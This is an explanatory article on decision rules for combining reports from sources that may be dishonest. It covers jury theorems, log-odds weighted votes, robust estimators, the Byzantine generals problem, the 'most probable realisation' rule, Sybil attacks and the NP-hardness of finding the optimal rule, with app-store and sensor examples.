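# Decision rules that reason over which sources are honest, and how they hold up against adaptive attackers

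## Why an attacker who knows the rule changes the problem

People and machines often make decisions based on reports from others. An app store uses user reports to judge whether a new app is malware, a router uses reports from other routers to pick a path through a network, and a control room averages readings from thermometers it cannot inspect. The person, device or program behind a report is a source. A decision rule is a function that turns reports into a decision or, if the reports are numbers, an estimate. Mathematicians have studied such rules since the eighteenth century, mostly assuming that sources make mistakes by accident. Since about 1980, computer scientists have also studied what a rule can guarantee when someone controls some of the sources and chooses their reports to cause a wrong decision.

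Some of the accounts that review an app in an app store belong to people who ran it and say what they saw. Others belong to the app's maker, or to a criminal who has broken into old accounts, and may report anything, including the truth. In *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*, Wang, Muller and Sun (2024) study a general version of this problem, in which several sources each report one option, exactly one decision is correct, and dishonest sources can report anything. They distinguish two senses of honesty. In the weaker sense, an honest source's report doesn't depend on the decision rule or on what the attackers do, but it can still be wrong. Their proofs make the stronger assumption that an honest source always reports the correct answer.

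### Votes among sources that only make mistakes

The oldest result in the field is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers and that each voter independently has the same probability p, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, a majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven, and about 98% with a hundred and one. This happens because the share of correct votes tends to get closer to 0.6, which is above one half, as the number of voters grows.

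Independence is a strong assumption even when nobody lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that common causes can undermine it, such as a witness whom every juror heard. If every reviewer of an app ran the same faulty virus scanner, a thousand reviews would be little more informative than one. In a version of the theorem that allows for common causes, larger groups still do better, but the majority's success rate levels off at the probability that the shared evidence favors the right answer, plus half the probability that it favors neither answer.

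When voters differ in skill, a plain majority wastes information. Nitzan and Paroush found the best rule in 1982, for independent voters of known skill and two answers that are equally likely beforehand. As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts, it is a weighted vote in which a source that is right with probability q gets the weight

log(q/(1−q)),

the logarithm of its odds of being right. The formula follows from comparing two products. If "malware" is correct, the probability of the reports received is q for each source that reported "malware", times 1−q for each that reported "safe"; if "safe" is correct, the q's and the (1−q)'s change places. Divide one product by the other, take logarithms, and a sum of these weights is left. In natural logarithms a source with q = 0.9 has weight 2.20 and a source with q = 0.6 has weight 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker sources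 to outvote the stronger one. A source with q = 0.3 has a negative weight, −0.85: it is wrong so reliably that its report counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

Both results assume that each source's accuracy stays the same however the decision-maker uses the votes. Even well-meaning jurors can violate this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty but reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent colleagues think he is innocent, so she decides to vote for innocence. If everyone reasons this way, the jury unanimously acquits a man every member thinks is guilty. Game theorists have found that carefully adjusting the voting rule can make sincere voting rational again, but this works because the jurors all want the correct verdict, and an attacker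 doesn't.

### A source that adapts

Wang and colleagues show the difficulty in an example with three sources, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and three options, A, B and C. The correct answer is A. Source 0 is honest and reports A. Sources 1 and 2 are dishonest, and source 1 has reported B. The decision-maker will receive either ABA or ABB, with the reports listed in source order, depending on what source 2 reports.

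Suppose the correct answer is A and the rule adopts source 2's answer, so ABA gives A and ABB gives B. Source 2 reports B, and the decision is wrong. The designer anticipates this and reverses the rule, so that ABA gives B and ABB gives A. Source 2 now truthfully reports A, and the decision is wrong again.

With these sources, the pattern ABB is certain under the original rule and impossible under the reversed one, so it has no probability until the designer fixes a rule. The calculation behind the log-odds vote derives the rule from the probability of the reports under each answer. When an attacker responds to the rule, those probabilities depend on the rule, so the calculation would need its own result as an input.

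The log-odds vote can itself produce the reversed rule used in the example. An analyst who does not know how often each source is right might instead enter the probability that each source is honest. Wang and colleagues try this with probabilities of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.42, which give weights of 0.27, 0.18 and −0.14 (in logarithms to base 10). If the three sources report B, A and B, option B scores 0.27 − 0.14 = 0.13 and loses to A, which scores 0.18. If they report B, A and A, B scores 0.27 and wins. The third source, which is the least likely to be honest, therefore decides the outcome, and it can cause a wrong decision by telling the truth. Their own rule picks the answer that the most probable group of honest sources could support. It ignores the third source and chooses B both times. Using each source's track record does not solve the problem either, because an attacker can report correctly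 while the record is being compiled.

Another response is to assume some pattern of attack. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) derives the best way for a central computer to combine yes-or-no reports from sensors when honest sensors err with one probability and compromised sensors deliver wrong reports with another. Without compromised sensors, the best rule is the majority vote. With them, the analyst must also assume how likely each combination of compromised sensors is. That assumption is hard to avoid, but the fixed error rate for compromised sensors is riskier, because the attacker sets that rate and can change it after reading the rule.

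An adaptive attacker knows the decision rule and chooses reports in response to it, as source 2 does. Wang and colleagues do not rely on keeping the rule secret, in line with a general principle of computer security that a system should stay safe when its design is public (they cite the American standards institute NIST).

In this simplest setting, the attacker cannot change which sources are honest. An honest set is one possibility for exactly which sources those are. Three sources allow eight honest sets, from the empty set to all three, and in the example the true one is {0}. Muller, Wang and Sun (2020) introduced the idea in *Provably Robust Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Sources of Information*, under the name "realisation". An honest set can have a probability before anyone has chosen a rule, because whether a criminal owns an account does not depend on how the app store counts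 votes. The designer can then work out under which honest sets a rule gives the correct answer whatever the other sources report. For the majority vote among three, these are the four sets with at least two members. If each source is honest with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the four sets together have probability 0.896. This is a lower bound on the rule's success rate, since attackers may happen to tell the truth. Condorcet's theorem gives the same figure as the exact success rate for three voters who are each right with probability 0.8.

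No rule gives the correct answer for every possible set of honest sources. If source 0 reports A and sources 1 and 2 report B, the correct answer could be A, with only source 0 honest, or B, with sources 1 and 2 honest. Any answer the rule gives is wrong in at least one of these cases.

Adding sources makes a majority decision more reliable, as Condorcet's theorem suggests, only if dishonest sources are rare enough. In one model in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026), each voter drawn for a panel is dishonest with probability α and then votes against the decision that the honest voters favour, while an honest voter supports it with a probability somewhat above one half. If that probability is 0.6, a random vote supports the decision with probability 0.6(1−α), which drops below one half once α passes one sixth. A larger panel reduces sampling error when α is below this threshold, but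 makes the attacker's result more certain when α is above it. An attacker who can choose whom to corrupt needs even fewer votes. If a hundred voters would split 60 to 40, turning eleven of the sixty reverses the result. Asking whether an attacker holds a majority, as is common, can therefore be the wrong test when honest sources disagree.

### When the reports are numbers

Suppose five thermometers in one room report 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees. The mean and the median (the middle value when the reports are sorted) are both 20. The trimmed mean drops the k lowest and k highest reports and averages the rest. With k = 1, it is the average of 19, 20 and 21, which is also 20. Now suppose an attacker takes over the thermometers one at a time, starting with the one that reads highest, and reports 1,000 degrees from each.

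| Dishonest thermometers | Mean | Trimmed mean (k = 1) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 215.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 411.4 | 346.3 | 20 |
| 3 | 607.4 | 673 | 1,000 |

The breakdown point is the smallest share of reports that an attacker must replace to push the estimate beyond any bound. With the five reports here, it is one fifth for the mean, two fifths for the trimmed mean and three fifths for the median. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the concept to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. Some authors, such as Loh (2023) in *Robust statistics*, instead use the largest share that an attacker can replace without doing unbounded harm, which gives zero for the mean and two fifths for the median. Under either definition, the median's breakdown point approaches one half as the number of reports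 grows, and no estimator that shifts along with the data (adding a degree to every report raises the estimate by a degree) does better.

Statisticians developed these estimators largely to handle accidents, such as a slipped decimal point. For that purpose, light trimming loses little efficiency, which is a measure of how well an estimator uses the data. The survey *Robust Estimation* compares estimators on data with up to 10% contamination. At 10%, the plain mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, while a 6% trimmed mean stays above roughly 95% over the whole range. But an adaptive attacker who knows that the rule discards extremes has no need to report 1,000. If the honest thermometers read 18, 19, 20 and 21 and he controls the fifth, he can place the trimmed mean anywhere between 19 and 20. A breakdown point marks when the damage becomes unlimited but doesn't measure its size before then,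 which is one reason Loh calls it a very rough notion.

Regret measures that smaller damage as the amount by which a rule does worse than a stated benchmark, usually a decision-maker who knows which sources are honest. If the true temperature is 20, someone who knew the four honest thermometers would average them, get 19.5 and miss by half a degree. The attacker can hold the trimmed mean at 19, a miss of one degree, so the regret is half a degree. Regret adds up over many decisions, so a rule that judges 90 apps correctly has a regret of seven if the informed benchmark judges 97 correctly. A regret figure means little without its benchmark, since a rule can look good merely because it was compared with a weak one.

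### The Byzantine generals

Much of the literature calls a source "Byzantine" if it may behave arbitrarily and in concert with others. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Lamport had noticed how much attention a rival problem drew because its author had presented it as a story about philosophers at a table, so he made up a story about generals. They were Albanian at first, because Albania was then a closed country and he expected no objections. They became Byzantine after Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians also lived elsewhere.

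In the story, divisions of an army surround a city and their generals communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of these generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

With three generals and one traitor, this is impossible if the messages are unsigned. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the order was "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if he did hear "retreat". A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. Lamport and colleagues extend the result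 to larger armies by letting each of three generals play the part of about a third of the army. They show that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so more than two thirds must be loyal. The threshold is no lower if the generals need only agree roughly, for example on a time of attack to within ten minutes.

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can cope with one traitor. Each lieutenant passes on the order he heard to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each honest lieutenant still has two correct versions and only one false one. If the commander lies, he may send three different orders, but all three lieutenants end up with the same three versions and reach the same result. With more traitors, the lieutenants must relay orders over more rounds, and the number of messages grows fast. With seven generals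 and two traitors, spreading a single order takes 156 messages. Signatures that nobody can forge remove the requirement that more than two-thirds of the generals be honest, because the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs two different orders by comparing them.

The app store has an easier problem than the generals because it decides alone, so a dishonest account cannot tell different stories to different listeners. Three generals cannot reliably reach agreement if one is dishonest, but a single decision-maker who takes the majority of three reports gets the correct answer if two honest sources both report it. In general, 2m + 1 sources are enough against m dishonest ones. An honest majority also helps when the honest sources differ. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026), which covers how severely to act against a suspected employee, proves that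 the median recommendation then lies within the range of the honest ones. If that range is wide, the attacker can still pull the outcome towards one end of it. The paper also tests a rule that limits every numerical report to within 0.05 of the system's own prior estimate before averaging. This keeps the result near that estimate even if every source is dishonest, though the estimate itself may be wrong.

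The generals can agree on a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty radar feeds several processors, solving the Byzantine generals problem ensures only that all the processors use the same reading, which may be meaningless. They recommend using several radars for an important input, but the processors still need a rule for combining the readings.

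## Choosing one answer when each source may be dishonest independently

Suppose an app store has to decide once whether to block a new app, and knows only what a few accounts report about it. Wang and colleagues, extending the work of Muller and colleagues, examine what a rule can guarantee in such a case if the decision-maker has a probability that each source is honest. As before, honest sources always report the one correct option. In the simplest case, each source's honesty is independent of the others', so discovering that one account belongs to a criminal doesn't make it more likely that the next one does. Only honesty has to be independent, so the attackers may still see what the honest sources report and agree on a common lie.

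### Which honest sets a rule can protect

Suppose three sources choose among options A, B and C, and A is correct. If sources 0 and 1 are honest, both report A and source 2 can report anything, so the decision-maker will receive AAA, AAB or AAC. These three patterns are the attack space of the honest set {0, 1}, which is the set of all patterns that could arrive if exactly those sources were honest. If only source 0 is honest, the attack space has nine patterns, and if no source is honest, it has all 27. Adding a source to an honest set only removes patterns from the attack space.

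A rule is non-manipulable under an honest set, or protects that set, if it gives the correct answer for every pattern in the attack space, whichever option is correct. A rule that protects {0} also protects {0, 1}, because every pattern that can arise when both sources are honest can also arise when only source 0 is honest.

A designer wants to protect as many honest sets as possible. Wang and colleagues prove that a rule can protect every honest set in a collection if and only if every pair of sets in it shares a source.

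The common source is necessary because of the conflict described earlier, in which source 0 reports A and sources 1 and 2 report B. That pattern belongs to the attack space of {0} when A is correct and to the attack space of {1, 2} when B is correct, so no rule can protect both sets. The same conflict arises between any two honest sets that share no source.

A common source is enough, as the following rule shows. If all members of some set in the collection reported the same option, the rule chooses that option. Two such sets cannot lead to different choices, because they share a source and that source reported only one option. If no set in the collection is unanimous, the rule may choose anything. When the true honest set is in the collection, its members all report the correct option, so the rule chooses it whatever the other sources report.

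The theorem turns a question about rules and lies into one about overlapping sets, which mathematicians study as intersecting families. It also implies that a rule can protect at most half of all honest sets. Each honest set has no member in common with its complement, the set of remaining sources, so a rule can protect at most one of the two.

With three sources, there are four complementary pairs of sets and only four ways to protect one set from each pair. If the rule protects {0}, every other set it protects must contain source 0, so the rule follows that source. Likewise, a rule that protects {1} or {2} follows source 1 or source 2. If the rule protects no single source, it must protect every set of two or more, so it is the majority vote.

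### The worst-case error

Protecting half of the honest sets can be a good result, because some honest sets are much more probable than others. Wang and colleagues call a rule ε-robust if it is wrong with probability at most ε, whatever the attackers report. The smallest such ε is the total probability of the honest sets the rule does not protect.

When the honest sources form a protected set, the rule is never wrong, so the error cannot exceed this total. It may be lower, because a set counts as unprotected if attackers can force an error for even one correct option, and they might be powerless when a different option is correct. The error can reach the total for any rule that protects one set in every complementary pair. If the honest sources form the unprotected set of a pair, the dishonest sources form the protected one. Whichever option is correct, the dishonest sources can all report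 the same wrong one, and the rule will choose it exactly as if they were honest.

The guarantee must hold whichever option is correct, so it doesn't depend on how common each option is. It also weights all mistakes equally. For example, a store might consult two accounts, each honest with probability 0.8, and block an app if either reports malware. Malware gets through only if both accounts are dishonest, which has probability 0.04. But one dishonest account is enough to block a safe app, which can happen with probability 0.36, so ε is 0.36. If the store follows only one account, ε falls to 0.20, but malware can get through five times as often. A store that considers malware far worse than lost sales could reasonably prefer the rule with the larger ε.

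### Following the most probable honest set

Wang and colleagues recommend the "most probable realisation" rule. For each reported option, the rule finds the most probable set of honest sources that could have produced the reports if that option were correct. The set must have at least one member, and all its members must have reported the option. The rule then chooses the option whose set is the most probable.

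If each source is honest independently, the probability that a particular set contains exactly the honest sources is the product of p for every source in the set and 1−p for every source outside it, where p is that source's probability of being honest. For example, suppose sources 0, 1 and 2 are honest with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The set {0, 1} then has probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224. The other seven sets' probabilities follow in the same way, and the eight sets form four complementary pairs.

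| More probable set | Probability | Its complement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2} | 0.336 | no source | 0.024 |
| {0, 1} | 0.224 | {2} | 0.036 |
| {0, 2} | 0.144 | {1} | 0.056 |
| {0} | 0.096 | {1, 2} | 0.084 |

Suppose the reports are ABB. The only honest set that supports A is {0}, with probability 0.096. The most probable honest set that supports B is {1, 2}, with probability 0.084, so the rule chooses A. Since sources 1 and 2 together cannot outweigh source 0, neither can alone, so the rule always follows source 0. Its worst-case error is the sum of the right-hand column, 0.024 + 0.036 + 0.056 + 0.084 = 0.200. Majority vote guarantees a correct answer when the honest set is {1, 2} but not when it is {0}, which raises the worst-case error to 0.212. Following source 1 alone gives 0.300, and following source 2 alone gives 0.400.

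No rule can do better than 0.200 with these sources, and the reasoning applies whenever each source is honest with a probability p of at least one half. Adding a source to an honest set replaces the factor 1−p by p, which never makes the set less probable, so the most probable set supporting an option contains everyone who reported it. When the more probable set of a complementary pair is the honest one, all its members report the correct option. The attackers do best to unite behind a single wrong option, since splitting up would leave each wrong option with fewer supporters, and reporting the correct option would only strengthen it. Even united, they form the less probable set of the pair, so the rule chooses the correct option.

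The rule thus protects the more probable set in every pair, and no rule can protect both. Its ε is therefore the sum of the smaller probability in each pair, which is the lowest ε any rule can achieve. The argument assumes that sets become more probable as they grow, which can fail when sources' honesty is correlated.

In the example, asking sources 1 and 2 gains nothing, because source 0 alone provides the same guarantee of 0.8. If source 2's probability were slightly higher, above about 0.632, majority vote would be the optimal rule. Adding a fourth source at 0.6 instead would let the other three outvote source 0 when they all agree, which would lower ε to 0.188.

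Combining sources helps more when they are equally reliable. With five sources, each honest with probability 0.8, the optimal rule is majority vote, which is right with probability at least 0.942 (ε about 0.058), compared with 0.896 for three such sources and 0.988 for eleven. Adding a fourth such source to three doesn't help, because any two of the four are exactly as likely to be the honest ones as the other two.

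Equal probabilities also create ties. Breaking them according to who sent a report keeps the guarantee, but breaking them according to what was reported can lose it. Suppose two accounts, each honest with probability 0.8, disagree. The honest sets supporting their reports are then equally probable. Breaking the tie in favor of one account gives ε = 0.20. Breaking it in favor of an option, such as "malware", blocks an app whenever either account objects and gives ε = 0.36.

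An ε of 0.200 bounds the procedure's probability of error before any reports arrive, but it doesn't mean that each particular decision is right with probability 0.8. Suppose attackers lie whenever source 0 is among them and otherwise tell the truth because they cannot win. Then sources 1 and 2 jointly contradict source 0 only when source 0 is lying, and a decision-maker who follows source 0 is wrong every time this happens. If he switched to majority vote after noticing the pattern, the attackers could change their behavior too, and his guarantee would drop to that of majority vote.

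Computer scientists had already met this optimization problem in database design. Amir and Wool (1998), in *Optimal availability quorum systems*, consider a user who must get permission from every server in one of several designated groups, or quorums, before changing shared data. Any two quorums must share a server so that two users cannot both get permission at once. Servers may crash but don't give false answers, and the designer wants to maximize the probability that at least one quorum is fully working. Replacing "working" with "honest" gives the problem above, which is to find the collection of overlapping sets with the greatest total probability. For servers that work more often than not, the best collection again takes the more probable set from each complementary pair. Amir and Wool also break ties by server, converting the weights to whole numbers and giving the first server one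 extra vote if the total is even.

### When the rule is a weighted vote

Amir and Wool weight each server's vote by the logarithm of its odds of working, the same formula that Nitzan and Paroush derived for jurors. The formula reappears because the log-probability of an honest set is a constant, the sum of log(1−p) over all sources, plus log(p/(1−p)) for each member of the set. The most probable set is therefore the one with the largest total log-odds. Wang and colleagues prove that if every probability is above one half, choosing the most probable honest set always gives the same decision as a log-odds vote.

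A juror's weight depends on the probability that his vote is correct, while the weight of a possibly dishonest source depends on the probability that it is honest. Using probabilities of honesty gives a lower bound on accuracy instead of an exact figure, as with the majority vote earlier. A designer can keep an existing weighted-vote program and change only its inputs and how its output is interpreted.

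The rules differ when a source is more likely dishonest than honest. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.65, 0.60 and 0.42, the log-odds vote chose A from the reports BAB and B from BAA, while the most-probable-set rule chose B both times. For the reports BAB, the most probable honest set supporting B is {0}, with probability 0.151. Adding source 2 would lower this to 0.109, so the rule leaves it out. The best set for A is {1}, with probability 0.122, and source 2 cannot strengthen A by switching to it, for the same reason. The rule therefore follows source 0 and has a guarantee of 0.65.

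The log-odds vote, with its negative weight, has a calculated guarantee of only 0.39. It is safe only if sources 0 and 1 are both honest. When they disagree, source 2's negative weight decides the outcome, so an attacker who controls only source 1 can win by reporting a wrong option even when sources 0 and 2 both honestly report the correct one.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, advise ignoring every source whose probability of being honest is below one half. They reject reversing such a source's reports because an attacker can adapt to the reversal, as in the earlier example of a reversed rule. Amir and Wool likewise give no vote to servers that fail more than half the time, as long as some better server exists.

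These sources have to be dropped before the smaller probabilities in each pair are added up. With 0.65, 0.60 and 0.42, the sum over all three sources would be 0.337. No rule can reach that error rate, because the more probable sets include both {0} and {1}, which have no source in common. Removing source 2 first gives the correct error rate of 0.35.

If every source is less than 50% likely to be honest, a fixed rule can do no better than to follow the most trustworthy one. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, this rule is right with probability at least 0.4. If there are only two options, tossing a coin does better, since it is right half the time whatever the attackers report, provided they cannot predict the coin.

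### Honest sources that make mistakes

All these guarantees assume that honest sources never err, and therefore that any disagreement proves some source is dishonest. Wang and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for many security decisions, such as whether an app is malware, when the honest sources have the same evidence. They accept that it doesn't hold when experts with different backgrounds recommend different investments, or when buyers with different tastes rate the same seller differently. Even in the app store, an honest user may have a faulty scanner.

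They reply that a designer can treat honest errors as malicious. If a source is honest with probability 0.8 and wrong one time in ten when honest, the designer sets its probability of honesty to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This is valid because an attacker can report anything, including whatever a mistaken honest source would have reported. It lowers the guarantee from 0.896 to 0.809 for a majority of three such sources, and from 0.942 to 0.862 for a majority of five.

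With two options, the guarantee falls entirely because the decision has become less reliable, not because the guarantee is too cautious. An attacker's best move against a majority vote is to back the one wrong option, which is also the option a mistaken honest source backs.

With many options, treating honest mistakes as attacks can be much too pessimistic, because attackers coordinate on a wrong option while honest mistakes are often spread across several. Suppose five honest sources are each right with probability 0.6, and no two mistaken sources ever choose the same wrong option. The option with the most support is correct whenever at least two sources are right, which has probability 0.913. The conservative calculation assumes that all mistaken sources choose the same wrong option, so it requires three correct reports and guarantees a probability of only 0.683. A designer who relied on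 the lower figure might use more sources than necessary or refuse to decide at all.

Counting errors as malice can also make the guarantee too optimistic, which is the more serious problem. Suppose again that each account is honest with probability 0.8, and that all the honest ones use the same virus scanner, which is wrong about one app in ten. Each account then has a 0.72 chance of being both honest and right. If we treat the mistakes of eleven accounts as independent, a majority has a guarantee of 0.942. But when the scanner is wrong, every honest account is wrong, so the true guarantee is 0.9 × 0.988, or about 0.89. Adding accounts would move the calculated figure towards 1, but the true one could never exceed 0.9. A designer who counts errors as malice therefore has to check whether errors, as well as dishonesty, are independent.

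### Where the probabilities come from

Wang and colleagues leave estimating the honesty probabilities to other methods. *A Difficulty in Trust Modelling* (2023) gives reasons to doubt that any general method can get them exactly right. It studies trust models, which turn a source's past behavior and other people's opinions of it into a number. That number doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An account that nobody has observed and an account with 500 correct and 500 incorrect reports may both score 0.5, but one more correct report should raise the first score far more than the second.

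The paper proves that a model without a measure of uncertainty can match a coherent set of beliefs only in very simple cases, such as when a source can behave in only two ways. Adding a measure of uncertainty solves the problem for direct observations. The paper also shows that no model can satisfy all its requirements once the model has to pass on second-hand opinions, and that certain networks of opinions can amplify a small discrepancy into an arbitrarily large error. Those networks are constructed worst cases. A store that keeps its own records on a dozen accounts and passes on no opinions avoids them, though its estimates will still be inaccurate.

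Bai and colleagues study how far an estimate can be off before it matters. They analyze the log-odds vote among independent sources, which uses the probability that each source is correct. If we replace this with the probability that each source is honest, their formula for the vote's accuracy also gives its guarantee against attackers, so their results carry over as long as the honesty probabilities are independent.

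They find that accuracy changes in steps. An error in a source's weight has no effect until it is large enough to change which groups of sources can outvote which others, and then accuracy jumps to a new level. Accuracy is highest on the step that contains the true probabilities. The example with true probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 shows this pattern when one estimate is wrong and the other two are right (the figures are calculations).

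| Wrong estimate | Rule that results | True guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | Follow source 0 | 0.800 |
| Source 0 at 0.95 | Follow source 0 | 0.800 |
| Source 0 at 0.70 | Majority vote | 0.788 |
| Source 2 at 0.50 | Follow source 0 | 0.800 |
| Source 2 at 0.70 | Majority vote | 0.788 |
| Source 2 at 0.95 | Follow source 2 | 0.600 |

The worst case in the table comes from overestimating a weak source so badly that it overrules all the others. Bai and colleagues saw a similar tendency in numerical tests with four sources and conclude that, if some error is unavoidable, it is usually better to underestimate. They suggest this is because a source with a high estimate sways many decisions, so an error in its estimate has a noticeable effect, while a source with a low estimate matters only in close votes. They do not prove this as a general rule, and in the table overestimating source 0 does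 no harm, because it already decides alone.

They do prove two results about estimates that are right on average, meaning that the true probabilities of sources with an estimate of 0.7 average 0.7, and likewise for every other value. The first is that the accuracy a decision-maker calculates from such estimates equals, on average, the accuracy he gets, however widely the true probabilities vary. For a fixed rule, the accuracy is a sum of products, and each source's probability appears once in each product. If the deviations from the estimates are independent, the average of each product is the product of the averages, so the deviations cancel out.

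The condition requires the true values to center on the estimate. The result does not apply if a source has a fixed true probability and the estimates scatter around it. In a simulation of this case, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the scatter grew.

Their second result limits what the decision-maker loses by not knowing the true values. If the true probability of each source lies within δ of the estimate p, the average loss is at most

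(ε/2) × the sum of δ/(1−p) over all sources,

where ε is the error calculated from the estimates. For estimates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and a δ of 0.05, this gives 0.054, and a tighter version of their bound gives 0.050. Both are generous. The average loss is greatest when each true value lies at one end of its range or the other with equal probability, and in that case a direct calculation over the eight combinations gives only 0.011. Bai and colleagues also found in their experiments that the number of sources makes little difference to the loss.

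A server that never failed during the measurement period would have infinite log-odds and decide every answer alone, although it may well fail later. Amir and Wool prevent this by shrinking every measured probability slightly towards one half, so that a measured failure rate of 0 becomes 0.0001. The server with the perfect record then has a weight of 9.2 in natural logarithms, and seven servers that each work 80% of the time can outvote it. Amir and Wool used this correction for a system of 14 machines measured over six months.

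This is a sensible precaution against luck, but it does little against attackers who deliberately build up a good record, which biases the estimates upwards. The first theorem of Bai and colleagues requires estimates that are right on average, and they leave biased ones to future work. Suppose source 0 is honest with probability 0.6, but the store estimates 0.8. The store will follow source 0 and calculate ε as 0.20, although the attacker can make it wrong with probability 0.40. With the true probabilities, it would follow source 1 and limit the error to 0.30.

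## Choosing one answer when dishonest sources may be controlled together

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many sources. For example, a criminal might open ten accounts in an app store, and all ten would be dishonest. The guarantees in the previous section don't cover this attack because they assume that each source's honesty is independent of the others'.

Those guarantees do cover attackers who only agree on what to report. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Alice and Bob are dishonest for unrelated reasons but decide to tell the same lie. But if one person runs both accounts, Alice is dishonest exactly when Bob is, which changes the probabilities of the honest sets. The correlation can also be negative. Attackers with few accounts may spread them over many apps, so finding one among an app's reviewers makes a second less likely.

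If three accounts are each honest with probability 0.8, the guarantee of a majority vote depends heavily on how their dishonesty is related.

| How dishonesty is related | Majority vote | Following one account |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| One person runs all three accounts | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Attackers take over exactly two accounts or none | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| Attackers never hold more than one account | 1.000 | 0.800 |

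In the third row, attackers control each of the three pairs of accounts with probability 0.1. Each account is still honest with probability 0.8, but asking three accounts is worse than asking one.

A designer who knows which accounts belong together can avoid much of the damage. Suppose six accounts review an app. Two belong to separate people, each honest with probability 0.8, and the other four belong to one person, who is honest with probability 0.7. If the designer treats all six as independent and uses the log-odds vote, the four accounts have a combined weight of 3.39 and outvote the other two, which have a combined weight of 2.77. The designer calculates a guarantee of 0.895, but the true guarantee is 0.700 because the owner of the four accounts can decide every case alone.

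The rule that follows the most probable honest set needs only the correct probabilities. An honest set containing only some of the four accounts has probability zero, so the rule treats the four as one source. It then becomes a majority vote among three owners, with a guarantee of 0.864.

### When the most probable honest set misleads

When sources are independent, following the most probable honest set gives the best possible guarantee. Wang and colleagues show that the rule can fall short of the best guarantee when honesty is correlated. In their example, the rule guarantees a correct answer with probability 0.5, while following one source guarantees it with probability 0.6. The following probabilities for three sources produce both figures.

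| Honest set | Probability |
|---|---|
| {0} | 0.3 |
| {2} | 0.2 |
| {0, 1} | 0.1 |
| {1, 2} | 0.4 |

If sources 1 and 2 contradict source 0, the rule picks their answer, because {1, 2} is more probable than {0}. If sources 0 and 1 contradict source 2, the rule picks the answer of sources 0 and 1, because {0} has probability 0.3 and {2} only 0.2. The rule never picks an answer that only source 1 gives, because source 1 is never the only honest source. The rule therefore amounts to a majority vote, which protects {0, 1} and {1, 2} and has a guarantee of 0.5. Always following source 2 would protect {2} and {1, 2}, for a guarantee of 0.6.

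The mistake occurs when sources 0 and 1 agree and source 2 reports something else. The rule picks the answer given by sources 0 and 1 because it counts {0}, the case in which only source 0 is honest, in that answer's favor. But in that case an attacker controls sources 1 and 2 and would make both report the same wrong option, which wins under this rule, so he has no reason to let source 1 support the correct answer. Picking the answer given by sources 0 and 1 therefore gains only the protection of {0, 1}, worth 0.1, and gives up {2}, worth 0.2.

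A designer who wrongly assumed the sources were independent would have done better here. The three sources are honest with overall probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so he would have followed source 2.

Wang and colleagues prove that the rule remains optimal if the distribution is monotonic, meaning that adding a source to an honest set never makes the set less probable. The example breaks this condition because adding source 1 to {0} lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.1.

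A Sybil attack usually violates it too. In the six-account case, adding one of the four linked accounts to a set that contains none of them lowers the set's probability to zero. The rule is still optimal there because a weaker condition holds, which Wang and colleagues also prove sufficient. This condition requires that if the best explanation for one group's reports is at least as probable as the best explanation for the opposing group's, the first group is also at least as likely as the second to be exactly the honest set.

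Even when the rule is not optimal, the total probability of the honest sets it fails to protect still limits its error.

### The search for the best rule

A rule can protect a collection of honest sets only if every two sets in it share a source, so the best rule protects the most probable such collection. With three sources, there are only four maximal collections, so a designer can check them all. There are 12 with four sources, 81 with five, and more than 1.4 million with seven.

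Wang and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also lead to fast methods for a large class of problems that have none known today. Their proof starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains k points that are all joined to each other by lines. They turn each line into a source and each point into an honest set made up of the sources for the lines that meet there. Two honest sets then share a source exactly when a line joins their points.

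All these honest sets get the same probability, 1/V, where V is the number of points. A rule that is right with probability at least k/V exists exactly when the network contains k points that are all joined to one another. (The paper prints k/V as the permitted error, but by its own definitions the error should be 1 − k/V.)

For example, a network might consist of a triangle with corners a, b and c, and a fourth point d joined only to c. Each line represents a source, and each point represents an honest set, made up of the lines that meet there, with probability 0.25. A rule can protect the sets for a, b and c, which gives a guarantee of 0.75. It cannot also protect the set for d, because that set shares no source with the sets for a and b. The largest group of points that are all joined to each other is obvious in a network this small, but no known method finds it quickly in every large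 network.

The list of honest sets can itself be a problem, because n sources have 2ⁿ of them, or 2,048 for 11 sources and more than a trillion for 40. Choosing among the sets is still hard when the list is short, as in the proof, where the networks produce only one honest set with positive probability per point.

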